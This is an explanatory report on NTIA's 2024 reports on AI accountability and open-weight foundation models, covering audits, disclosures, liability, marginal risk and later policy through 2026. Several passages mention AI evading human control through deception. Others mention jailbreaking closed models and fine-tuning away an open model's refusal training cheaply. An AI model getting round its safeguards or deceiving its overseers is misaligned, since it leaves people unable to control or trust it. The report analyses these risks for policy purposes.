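# NTIA's 2024 reports on AI accountability and open-weight models

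## The agency, its two reports and their legal standing

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In 2024 it published two reports on artificial intelligence. The March report covered accountability, meaning how people outside an AI company can find out whether a system does what the company claims, and what should follow when it doesn't. The July report covered open-weight models, which are models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Both reports are advice to the rest of the government. They don't bind AI companies, and NTIA has no power to write rules that bind them.

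That limit follows from the agency's job. NTIA says it manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum, runs broadband grant programs, develops policy on the internet economy (such as privacy, copyright and cybersecurity), represents the government in the body that coordinates internet domain names, and conducts telecommunications research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists the statutes behind this work in *National Telecommunication and Information Administration (NTIA)*. They cover spectrum, radio research, emergency communications and broadband grants, and none lets NTIA license, inspect or fine an AI developer. The agency's only strong leverage is grant money, which goes to states and telecom companies.

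President Carter created NTIA by executive order in 1978, and Congress later wrote it into law. By statute, its head is an assistant secretary of commerce, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Alan Davidson held the post under President Biden when the agency took up AI. NTIA most likely came to AI through its internet work, since questions about trustworthy AI overlap heavily with questions about online privacy and security. Its stated aim in 2023 was to find policies that would help AI systems earn the public's trust. Davidson made a broader case in the press release for the July report, saying that the openness of the most powerful systems "will affect competition, innovation and risks" (NTIA, 2024). The operation was small. According to the Future of Life Institute, NTIA asked for $3 million and four positions for fiscal 2025 to set up a policy lab for AI and other emerging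 technologies.

### The 2023 request for comment and the March report

NTIA issued a request for comment on AI accountability on 13 April 2023. In a request for comment, an agency formally puts questions to the public and collects the written answers in a docket. This one had 34 questions about what the agency calls AI assurance, meaning audits, assessments, certifications and other ways of showing outsiders that a system deserves trust. NTIA asked what a company should test before and after it deploys a system, what a certificate would need to be meaningful, and which forms of oversight from other industries might work for AI. It also asked whether the government should require audits or licenses, and what part federal agencies should play.

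NTIA took its standard of trustworthiness from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. By NIST's criteria, a trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, protective of privacy, explainable, accountable and transparent, and fair, with harmful bias managed.

The public submitted more than 1,440 separate comments. According to the web edition of the March report, NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), an employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations or people writing on their behalf. Of the latter group, 48% (roughly 84) came from industry and its trade associations, 37% (roughly 65) from advocacy nonprofits, and 15% (roughly 26) from universities and other research bodies.

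These proportions matter because NTIA often describes what commenters agreed on. When it reports that over 90% of organizational commenters stressed data protection and privacy, it means 90% of the 175 organizations, not of all 1,440 commenters. People also choose whether to comment on a federal docket, so the totals are a poor guide to public opinion and better evidence of which arguments interested parties had ready in mid-2023.

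NTIA published the result on 27 March 2024 as the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*. Its principal author was Ellen P. Goodman, a Rutgers University law professor. Goodman and the NTIA staff wrote about developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, but left aside end users, who can also cause harm. They looked for measures that apply across industries. They said little about copyright, which the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office were already studying, and on personal data they mostly called for Congress to pass a privacy law. The report ends with eight recommendations to the federal government. Goodman and the staff did not try to settle what to do about downloadable models, because the President had by then ordered a separate study of them.

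### Section 4.6 and the July report

Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register printed it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In Section 4.6, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce two tasks to carry out through the assistant secretary who heads NTIA.

Biden's executive order gave Commerce two tasks concerning powerful AI models with widely available weights. The first was to hold a public consultation, asking companies, academics, civil society and other interested parties about the models' risks, benefits and other implications, and about suitable policy and regulation. The second was to report to the President on the same matters, with policy and regulatory recommendations. Commerce had to consult the Secretary of State on both tasks, presumably because weights posted online can be downloaded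 in other countries. For the report, it also had to consult the heads of other relevant agencies.

Section 4.6 did not cover every downloadable model. It covered "dual-use foundation models", a term the order defines. Such a model

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (it trains by predicting parts of the data itself, without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, which for practical purposes means weights;
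- is useful in a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws to carry out powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

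A model meets this definition if someone could easily modify it to be dangerous, even if it isn't dangerous as released. It also meets the definition even if the developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Both provisions make sense for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards. The size threshold is cruder, since NTIA treated foundation models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition regardless of what they could do.

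NTIA published its second request for comment in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024. It drew 332 comments, less than a quarter as many as the first request, and the agency also held two public events with policy and technology experts. On 30 July 2024 it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but did not rule out restricting them later, so the government should monitor the risks and be ready to act.

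### What changes when a developer releases the weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, a computer runs through many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output better meets the developer's objective. The model also depends on other things, including its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations), training data and training procedure, but most of the money spent on training goes into producing the weights. Someone who has the weights and code for the architecture has a working model and doesn't need the original data.

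Many developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights. In 2024 NTIA listed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI among the developers that had published weights, though not always those of their best models. It named three consequences of publishing.

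Anyone can modify an open-weight model. Users can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also merge several models, prune away parts of one, or quantize it, which means storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. All of this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and whoever does it can share the altered copy. Closed models have a milder version of the same problem, because users can "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts and some developers let customers fine-tune a model through its programming interface. NTIA judged that open-weight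 models still have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

The developer also loses control of the model and can no longer see what people do with it. It can't ban an abusive user, moderate what the model produces or take the weights back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them. NTIA's example was Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. In practice, publishing weights is close to irreversible. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can patch it for everyone at once, but if the model is open, the company can only publish a better version and can't make people switch to it.

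Users can run an open-weight model on their own hardware or on rented machines. This appeals to hospitals and banks, which can use the model without sending patient or customer records to the developer. But the developer then has no logs in which to spot misuse. NTIA added that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, and that size and use affect how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. More oversight may therefore remain for the largest models, which are the ones Biden had asked about.

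Besides deciding whether to release a model's weights, a developer can publish or withhold the code, training data and documentation separately. It can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages so that problems show up early. It can attach a license that forbids certain uses, though NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce. A company can also build a closed product on an open model. The July recommendations on restricting access cover only the release of weights to the general public.

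### Standing since January 2025

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service records this in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer on a newer order.

Rescinding the order had a limited effect on the July report. It ended the instruction in Section 4.6, but NTIA had carried out that instruction almost six months earlier. The report remains an agency's published analysis. It was never a regulation and imposed no duties that a new president would need to lift. However, the President who had requested the advice had left office, and the order no longer gave any agency a reason to act on it. The term "dual-use foundation model" can still be used, but its definition is no longer part of a presidential order in force.

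The March report depended less on the order, since NTIA had begun work on it more than six months before Biden signed the order. Goodman and the staff still counted on the order in places. For example, they expected NIST's testing work under it to inform guidelines for AI audits.

In 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, another order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service finds that some of the order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's order, and describes its approach as voluntary oversight without a licensing requirement. That similarity doesn't give NTIA's two reports any new legal force.

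NTIA's site still carried the web edition of the July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), in January 2026, and that of the March report in February. This is weak evidence that the agency still agrees with them, and its emphasis has clearly changed. In June 2026 NTIA, now run by Arielle Roth, described the goal as "U.S. AI dominance" on its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*. On the same page, it still promises policies to verify that AI systems work as claimed and without causing harm, a promise that would fit in the March report.

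The AI projects themselves sit closer to the agency's traditional business. In November 2025 it put out a paper on AI in 9-1-1 call centers, which appears in NTIA's *Publications*. In March 2026 it held the *Innovation Fund AI RAN Listening Session*, a meeting with industry about building AI into mobile phone networks. (Newer government documents may not use the word "AI" at all. Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead, as the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page explains.)

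NTIA's most consequential AI task in 2026 concerns state law. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It requires a policy notice linking the about $21 billion left over from NTIA's $42 billion broadband program to whether a state has AI laws that the administration considers "onerous".

The order also calls for a list of certain state laws, including those that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. Telecompetitor's *NTIA's Roth Addresses Remaining BEAD Funds* quotes the passage. The assignment is awkward for NTIA, which recommended more disclosure by AI companies in March 2024. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a disclosure law can be constitutional, but much would depend on who decides which laws violate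 the First Amendment.

The notice was due in March 2026. Roth told lawmakers at a House hearing on 30 June that there was "no final decision" on it, Roll Call reported in *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September NTIA announced a new round of broadband construction grants and left other uses of the money to later guidance, Roll Call reported in *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Six senators (three Democrats, two Republicans and an independent) were still pressing for that guidance at the end of September, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. In mid-October the agency was waiting for new coverage maps before going ahead with the construction round, Neenan (2026) wrote in *NTIA Focused on Making New BEAD Round as Accurate as possible*.

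## Accountability as a chain from information to consequences

Outsiders can hold an AI company to account only if they know something about its system, can test it, and can make the company answer for what they find. Goodman and the NTIA staff built the March report on that sequence, which they called the AI accountability chain. It begins with the information a company publishes, the documentation it keeps and the access it gives to outsiders. Evaluators use this information in audits and in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Courts, regulators and customers then act on the results. Neither information nor evaluation is enough alone, since a company can publish a great deal about a flawed system and keep selling it. The staff therefore called them "accountability inputs".

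### A résumé screener in the chain

Suppose a software company trains a system to rank job applicants, using the résumés of people its customers hired. A hospital buys the system and uses it to choose whom to interview. A nurse applies, and the hospital turns her down without anyone reading her résumé.

The developer knows what data went into the system but not who applies to this hospital. The hospital does know, but it may not know whether the training data resemble its applicants. Goodman and the staff used nearly the same case to show why employers need information from developers. One of their commenters, the Institute for Workplace Equality, explained that job applicants often differ from current employees, so a system trained on data about employees can misjudge applicants. The nurse knows least and may not even know that software ranked her, in which case she won't think to complain.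 In New York City she would find out, because the city requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring.

Suppose an auditor collects the system's inputs and outputs and finds that it selects 30 of every 100 men for interview but only 18 of every 100 women, or 60% of the men's rate. This doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, since the two groups might differ in relevant experience, but it is a good reason to investigate further. The auditor can find the disparity without access to the model's internals. Finding its cause would probably require the training data and the developer's records of its design choices.

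The nurse could use the auditor's finding to bring a discrimination claim, when otherwise she would have only a rejection letter. A regulator could also investigate, and other hospitals could buy a different system. But the auditor can't make the finding unless the hospital kept a record of whom the system ranked and how.

Real cases don't always follow this order. In an American lawsuit each side can demand documents from the other, so the lawsuit, itself a consequence, sometimes produces the information. Researchers can also test a public-facing system without the developer's help. But the nurse would need some grounds to sue before she could demand documents, and outsiders can't simply log in to a hospital's hiring software.

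### What developers and deployers owe

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on the organizations that deploy algorithms, because those organizations make the decisions that matter most for society. The nurse's case partly supports this view, since the hospital decided that nobody would read the résumés. But the hospital can't correct a bias in training data it has never seen.

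Goodman and the staff concluded that developers and deployers should both answer for an AI system, each according to its role. Developers should tell deployers what the system is for and where it fails. Deployers should report back on how they changed it and what happened when they used it, because some risks appear only in use. A deployer that fine-tunes a model also takes on some of a developer's responsibilities. The staff didn't work out how to divide the blame when both have contributed to a harm, and said this would need attention elsewhere.

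### The eight recommendations

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) sorts the eight recommendations into three groups.

| Group | What the government should do |
|---|---|
| Guidance | 1. Work with outside groups on guidelines for AI audits and auditors |
| Guidance | 2. Improve standard disclosures about AI systems |
| Guidance | 3. Recommend how existing liability rules should apply to AI, and supplement them where necessary |
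| Support | 4. Invest in people and tools, including test data, computing power, access for evaluators and international standards |
| Support | 5. Fund research on testing AI, giving researchers access and tracing where content came from |
| Regulatory requirements | 6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, as needed |
| Regulatory requirements | 7. Build the capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across industries |
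| Regulatory requirements | 8. Make government suppliers, contractors and grantees adopt sound AI practices in the work it pays for |

Policymakers could take up any of these without the others. Agencies could start the disclosure work without new legislation, though NTIA thought a law might speed it up. The requirements are harder because only some agencies already have the power to order evaluations, and others would need it from Congress.

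The seventh recommendation addresses a gap in expertise, since a health or banking regulator knows its own industry but may not know enough about AI to write rules for it. Google DeepMind suggested a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which a central body such as NIST would guide the specialist regulators. NTIA wanted a central capacity of this kind but left open whether to put it in an existing agency or a new one. The eighth recommendation relies on the government's purchasing power. NTIA hoped that companies that adopted better practices to win federal contracts would help spread them through the rest of the economy.

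### Standard disclosures and "nutrition labels"

In 2024, developers already published several kinds of documents about their models. A datasheet describes the training data. A model card covers one model's intended uses, performance and limits, and a system card explains how several models work together in a product. The problem was that each company decided what to include.

Goodman and the staff compared some of these disclosures. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, including 67% from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta said only that it used a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had put together the training data. BigScience, a research project, published a short model card, a detailed data card and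 a technical paper for its model BLOOMZ. When disclosures differ this much, a reader can't compare the models or tell whether a company is hiding the missing information or doesn't have it.

NTIA's remedy was a standard format, possibly including an AI "nutrition label" like the one on packaged food. The label would briefly present the most important facts in the same form for every product, and experts could consult fuller documents. Twilio, a communications software company, had already designed such a label. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had told the agency that long model cards weren't serving users or the people AI systems affect, and a short label would presumably help.

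Food labels are an imperfect analogy for AI labels. They work because laboratories agree on how to measure salt, but there is no such agreement on how to measure a model's fairness or reliability, and a neat label could make a weak test look authoritative. A developer could complete some lines of a label, such as the source of the training data, just by reporting honestly, but others would have to wait for better evaluation methods.

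Companies also worry about trade secrets. The International Center for Law & Economics, another commenter, warned that making firms reveal their data sources could expose valuable know-how and have a chilling effect. Goodman and the staff accepted that disclosure has limits, and proposed giving some information only to regulators or vetted researchers and letting evaluators query a model through a controlled programming interface. How well this works depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The auditor in the hiring example can compare men's and women's results without learning how the model works. But the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studied dangerous abilities in AI models, argued that auditors who want to know what a thief could do with a stolen model need the same access as the thief. In that case, the company has to trust the auditor with its secrets.

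The staff wanted better information about AI output too. For example, a developer can build an invisible watermark into a generated image that software can detect. Publishers can instead attach a signed record of where a picture came from. Neither method shows that the content is true. Watermarks are also hard to enforce for open models, because users can change the software that adds them.

### Who evaluates, and against what

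Companies test their own systems, and Goodman and the staff wanted them to continue. Internal tests can catch problems early and give an outside evaluator something to check. But the staff thought independent evaluation might be necessary for the riskiest systems.

An auditor can check what a company claims. If the résumé company advertises that its rankings match those of human recruiters 90% of the time, an auditor can test whether they do. The answer is close to a yes or no, and a false claim may already break consumer protection law. But if the recruiters were biased, the claim could be true and the system still unfair. To catch this, the auditor has to measure the system against a standard that the company didn't choose.

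Such standards were the weak point in 2024. Commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had settled what to audit against. The staff proposed starting with what auditors could already do. At a minimum, they wrote, an audit should be able to check a company's claims about performance and its internal controls. Broader audits should use methods that others can repeat and inspect. Where no standard exists yet, evaluators would have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods. This is a sensible order of work, but until standards are settled, an agency could order an audit that two competent auditors would carry out quite differently.

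NTIA's sixth recommendation was nevertheless that agencies require evaluation of AI that poses a high risk to people's rights or safety, sometimes before release and again during use. A system might also need to be certified. NTIA wanted agencies to judge the risk from how and where people use a system. That works well for a résumé screener, which has one job and obvious stakes, but a general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because one customer might use it to write birthday poems and another to rank job applicants. Goodman and the staff acknowledged the difficulty and called promising a draft list from the White House budget office of uses that federal agencies should presume to affect rights or safety.

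Much of industry, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, preferred voluntary measures. OpenAI favored voluntary commitments on issues such as testing before release, while Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labor unions, argued that self-certification mostly shows that a company followed guidelines that it or its industry wrote. NTIA staff expected some companies to commission evaluations in their own interest, but thought that legal requirements might also be necessary to hold companies accountable for their choices. That seems right, because companies that expect to do badly in an audit are the least likely to volunteer for one.

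A compulsory audit can still be a bad one. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that companies may avoid hiring rigorous auditors. In 2023, Goodman and Julia Trehu had coined the term "audit-washing" for weak audits that make a system look better than it is. The staff proposed federal money for independent evaluators and said that the government should be able to run evaluations itself, as a backstop. Prizes and research grants would give some evaluators an income that doesn't depend on the companies they test, but would do less to improve ordinary commercial audits, where the company chooses and pays the auditor.

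A regulator's inspection avoids this conflict of interest because the inspector works for the public. An inspector can also have legal power to demand records, whereas an auditor usually sees only what a contract allows. The Alignment Research Center suggested as a model the Federal Reserve teams that work inside every major bank in New York. NTIA's sixth recommendation includes both inspections and independent evaluations but does not specify when an agency should choose one over the other. One drawback of inspections is that the government would have to compete with AI companies for skilled staff.

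### Registries of incidents and audits

A nurse rejected by hospital hiring software sees only that one rejection. If 40 hospitals use the same software and each gets a few complaints, people may miss the pattern unless someone collects the complaints. NTIA suggested that a federal body keep registries of AI incidents, high-risk uses and audits.

Goodman and the staff said an incident registry should include near misses as well as actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, was already working on a database of AI incidents. The staff saw that a registry could easily stay empty because companies have little reason to report their own failures. The government might need to reward or require reporting, and the public would need an easy way to report problems.

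A group of commenters called the AI Policy and Governance Working Group proposed a register of audits that the public could consult on request. Alternatively, auditors could report to a regulator. A register would make it easier to spot a company that changes auditors after a bad result, which would help with the problem of auditor independence. But an audit may describe a weakness that an attacker could use, and the staff wanted any register to take account of that.

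### Liability

The fourth chapter of the March report covers the three sources of consequences in the chain: liability rules, regulatory enforcement and market pressure. Liability means legal responsibility for harm, usually including a duty to pay for it. NTIA recommended that federal agencies work with outside groups on how existing liability rules apply to AI and whether to add to them. The purpose was to clarify who is responsible for a harm at each stage between the developer and the person harmed.

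This recommendation calls for further recommendations and leaves the hard questions about liability open. In the nurse's case, a court might hold the hospital responsible because it made the hiring decision, the developer because it built the biased system, or both. The law might require her to prove carelessness, or it might make a company pay for a defective product however careful it had been. Legislators could let a company use a clean audit as a defense, which would encourage audits but also give companies more reason to seek a lenient auditor. NTIA couldn't have settled these questions alone, since courts and state legislatures make most American liability law.

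Liability can also weaken the chain. Researchers who test a system without permission risk claims that they broke its terms of service or infringed copyright. Several commenters asked for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who study AI risks in good faith. Goodman and the staff listed this liability among the main risks of outside access, along with leaks of trade secrets and personal data.

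### Civil rights and present harms

Most of the harms in the March report were already possible in 2024. Goodman and the staff listed discrimination, invasions of privacy, sexual images made without consent, excessive monitoring of workers and false information, among others. They treated threats to people's rights and threats to safety equally when deciding which systems deserve extra scrutiny. A biased hiring tool can therefore count as high-risk even if it could never injure anyone.

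The staff relied on the law and norms of each field, such as housing, employment or lending, to determine which differences in treatment are unacceptable, and didn't propose a new definition of discrimination. Four federal bodies, including the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had stated in April 2023 that they would enforce existing law against automated systems. An evaluation that finds illegal discrimination in those fields can therefore lead to legal enforcement. Where no law forbids the harm, an evaluation may lead only to bad publicity.

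Testing for bias raises a privacy problem, because an auditor may need personal data. To learn whether a lender's system treats racial groups differently, for example, someone has to know or estimate the applicants' race. The staff suggested collecting less data, obscuring sensitive details and using technical methods that protect privacy. Many commenters wanted people from marginalized communities to take part in evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed to environmental impact assessments, which involve the public from the start.

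The most common complaint among individual commenters, made by about 47% of them, was that AI companies train on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Some also feared for creators' jobs. NTIA mostly left copyright to other offices, so the report contains little about this complaint.

### What happened to the recommendations

When Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, he removed the basis for the NIST testing work behind the first recommendation. He also ended the order's requirement that AI companies share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. Agencies could still use their powers under other laws, including anti-discrimination laws. Several of the remaining recommendations call for continuing work, such as research and training, with no obvious date for judging success or failure.

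The Trump administration later took up voluntary outside checks on advanced AI. In June 2026 the President signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, though developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

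The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the White House published the accord's first deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date they are to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

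The external auditors resemble the independent evaluators in NTIA's sixth recommendation, but the administration may not have taken the idea from NTIA, since outside audits are common in other industries. The arrangement is weaker than the one NTIA recommended for high-risk systems because no agency requires it. Each company hires its own auditor, a situation the Center for Democracy & Technology warned about, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The companies have a date for hiring the auditors, but Stan noted that they have none for finishing the audits.

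## Marginal risk and what open weights add

In its July report, NTIA examined the marginal risks and benefits of publishing a model's weights, meaning the harm and good this adds compared with closed models and other technologies. For example, if a scammer could get the same phishing email from a closed chatbot, an open model that writes one adds no marginal risk.

A risk had to meet three conditions to count as marginal:

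- It is greater when a dual-use foundation model's weights are public than when they are private.
- It is greater with dual-use foundation models than with other technology, such as search engines, or with AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from models that developers have yet to release, and goes beyond the risk from weights that people can already download.

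NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It thought the comparison with existing downloads mattered most for proposals to restrict weights, because a restriction can't recall copies people already have.

NTIA focused on marginal risk to avoid stricter rules for open models than for equally risky alternatives. It cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. But the three conditions don't include this caveat, so an official who applied them mechanically would miss it.

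### Where the idea comes from

For its chapter on societal risks, NTIA quoted a definition of marginal risk from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. The definition makes the same comparison with closed models and other technologies, but covers only intentional misuse. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, though they weren't writing on their employers' behalf. Some of the 25 had already proposed the idea of marginal risk in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI.

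Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security. An analyst first describes the attacker and the attack, estimates the risk without open models, and lists the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how hard the new risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't show on its own that open models add to the risk.

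They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers have had such tools for years and defenders can use the new ones too. That conclusion assumes defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop takes skill and closed image generators have guardrails, but anyone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person.

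Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide on a release, and that it covers only risks people have already thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over. NTIA largely left out loss of human control too, although Biden's order had listed it among the three dangers that define a dual-use model. In an endnote, the agency called the risk speculative and said it couldn't yet discuss it in depth.

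### What commenters made of it

NTIA found that commenters generally agreed with a marginal-risk approach. They agreed less about what followed from it.

Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, wanted NTIA to compare open models with closed models and older technologies. It also argued that making American open models broadly available serves the national interest, according to *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selection of filings compiled by the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open source. The software company Databricks went further and said developers should be free to publish even the most advanced models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told NTIA to be wary of warnings from AI companies that want protection from competitors. Google and Microsoft, which had published some models and kept others closed, took a middle position.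 Google asked for a rigorous assessment of benefits and risks, and Microsoft wanted risk assessments to focus on the specific features of open weights that create danger.

OpenAI (2024) kept its flagship models closed but had published others, such as the speech recognition model Whisper, and said that the best American AI ecosystem would include both kinds. It based its argument for closed models partly on a case in which it and Microsoft found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their work, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. NTIA concluded from the same case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. The two readings are compatible. Developers have a chance to catch misuse of their closed models, but the case doesn't show how much they miss.

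Among civil society groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology, in *NTIA’s Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), supported assessing marginal risk and wanted the comparison to include smaller models, whose spread would be much harder to control. New America's Open Technology Institute, in *OTI Urges NTIA to Encourage the Development of a Strong Open-Source AI* (2024), asked for policies to help open models flourish.

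The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI that surpasses humans, was further from the majority. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) deals mainly with the loss of human control, which both NTIA and the academics had set aside. MIRI accepted in a summary, *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), that the models of the time probably posed no catastrophic risk. It worried that later models might, and that developers could not reliably predict a model's abilities before training it or rule out unexpected ones afterward.

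### The argument against restrictions, and two objections

NTIA argues that restricting open weights is worthwhile only if it prevents harm. A restriction can't prevent harm that people would do anyway with a closed model, a search engine or weights they already have, so the government should look at the harm new releases would add. Restrictions also have drawbacks, such as slowing safety research and driving investment and talent to other countries. NTIA concluded that the evidence in 2024 didn't show enough added harm to justify these drawbacks, so it recommended leaving open weights unrestricted for the time being.

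The marginal risk of an open model depends partly on how well companies guard their closed models, so a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date even if no one releases anything new. NTIA cited researchers who had removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. An open model stripped in this way adds little risk if closed models are also easy to misuse, but it adds more if their developers then improve the safeguards.

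A more serious problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the government restricts a model only if it raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by at least five percentage points. Developers then publish ten models over three years, and each raises that chance by another two points. None would be restricted, but the novice's chance would have risen by 20 points.

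Each decision in this example makes sense by itself. Blocking the tenth model would save only two points, since the other nine are already online. But deciding release by release is a mistake, because a rule covering all ten would have saved the full 20. NTIA's wording allows such a rule, since it refers to restricting a "set" of future models. The government could also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in January 2024. NTIA's definition doesn't include a fixed baseline, but the sample thresholds in its monitoring plan are levels of danger, not increases, so they would detect a slow rise. Foreign releases are harder to deal with. If developers abroad published eight of the ten models, an American rule could have saved at most four points.

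The other objection is that missing evidence favors release. Under NTIA's approach, anyone who wants a restriction has to show that open weights add to the risk, so if nobody has done the study, the release goes ahead. NTIA admitted much of this, noting that researchers mostly study models that are already public and that the evidence for a restriction might therefore arrive only after the dangerous model has been released. By then a restriction would be too late, whereas the government can always lift one that turns out to be unnecessary.

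NTIA answered that a ban would itself prevent people from gathering evidence. That is a good reply where outside researchers need the weights, for example to study how a model works internally. It is less convincing for dangerous abilities, which a developer can test before release. OpenAI proposed that developers run such tests on models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. For an open release, they would also test modified versions, including ones fine-tuned as a malicious user might. OpenAI would have exempted cheaper models, for which testing could use up much of the budget.

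The amount of evidence demanded should also depend on the harm. Fraud and fake images tend to appear case by case, which gives the government time to respond. A single engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone had collected data on marginal risk. The objection is therefore strong for rare catastrophes and fairly weak for most everyday misuse.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and foreign militaries

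NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources on the internet. This is the firmest finding on risk in the July report, but NTIA stated it more firmly than its evidence supports. In the same chapter, NTIA called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines unclear, and warned that earlier tests might not have covered every available model. An endnote mentions a possible exception, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold. The finding is best read as a summary of a few early studies of chatbots. Kapoor and colleagues cited two that found language models gave people little more access to dangerous biological information than the internet did. Information may not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

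NTIA was more concerned about biological design tools, which can generate new biological information, while chatbots mostly repeat published information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, an open model that works with DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that leaving dangerous abilities out of an open model doesn't guarantee that it will never have them.

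NTIA judged that the marginal risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably varied with the kind of attack and the attacker's skill. Criminals had already used Llama 2 to help design a tool for stealing employees' login details. But powerful hacking tools were already free online, and attackers might not bother to replace methods that worked. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of deceiving people. Defenders benefit too, because they can adapt open models to detect threats without sending sensitive data to another company.

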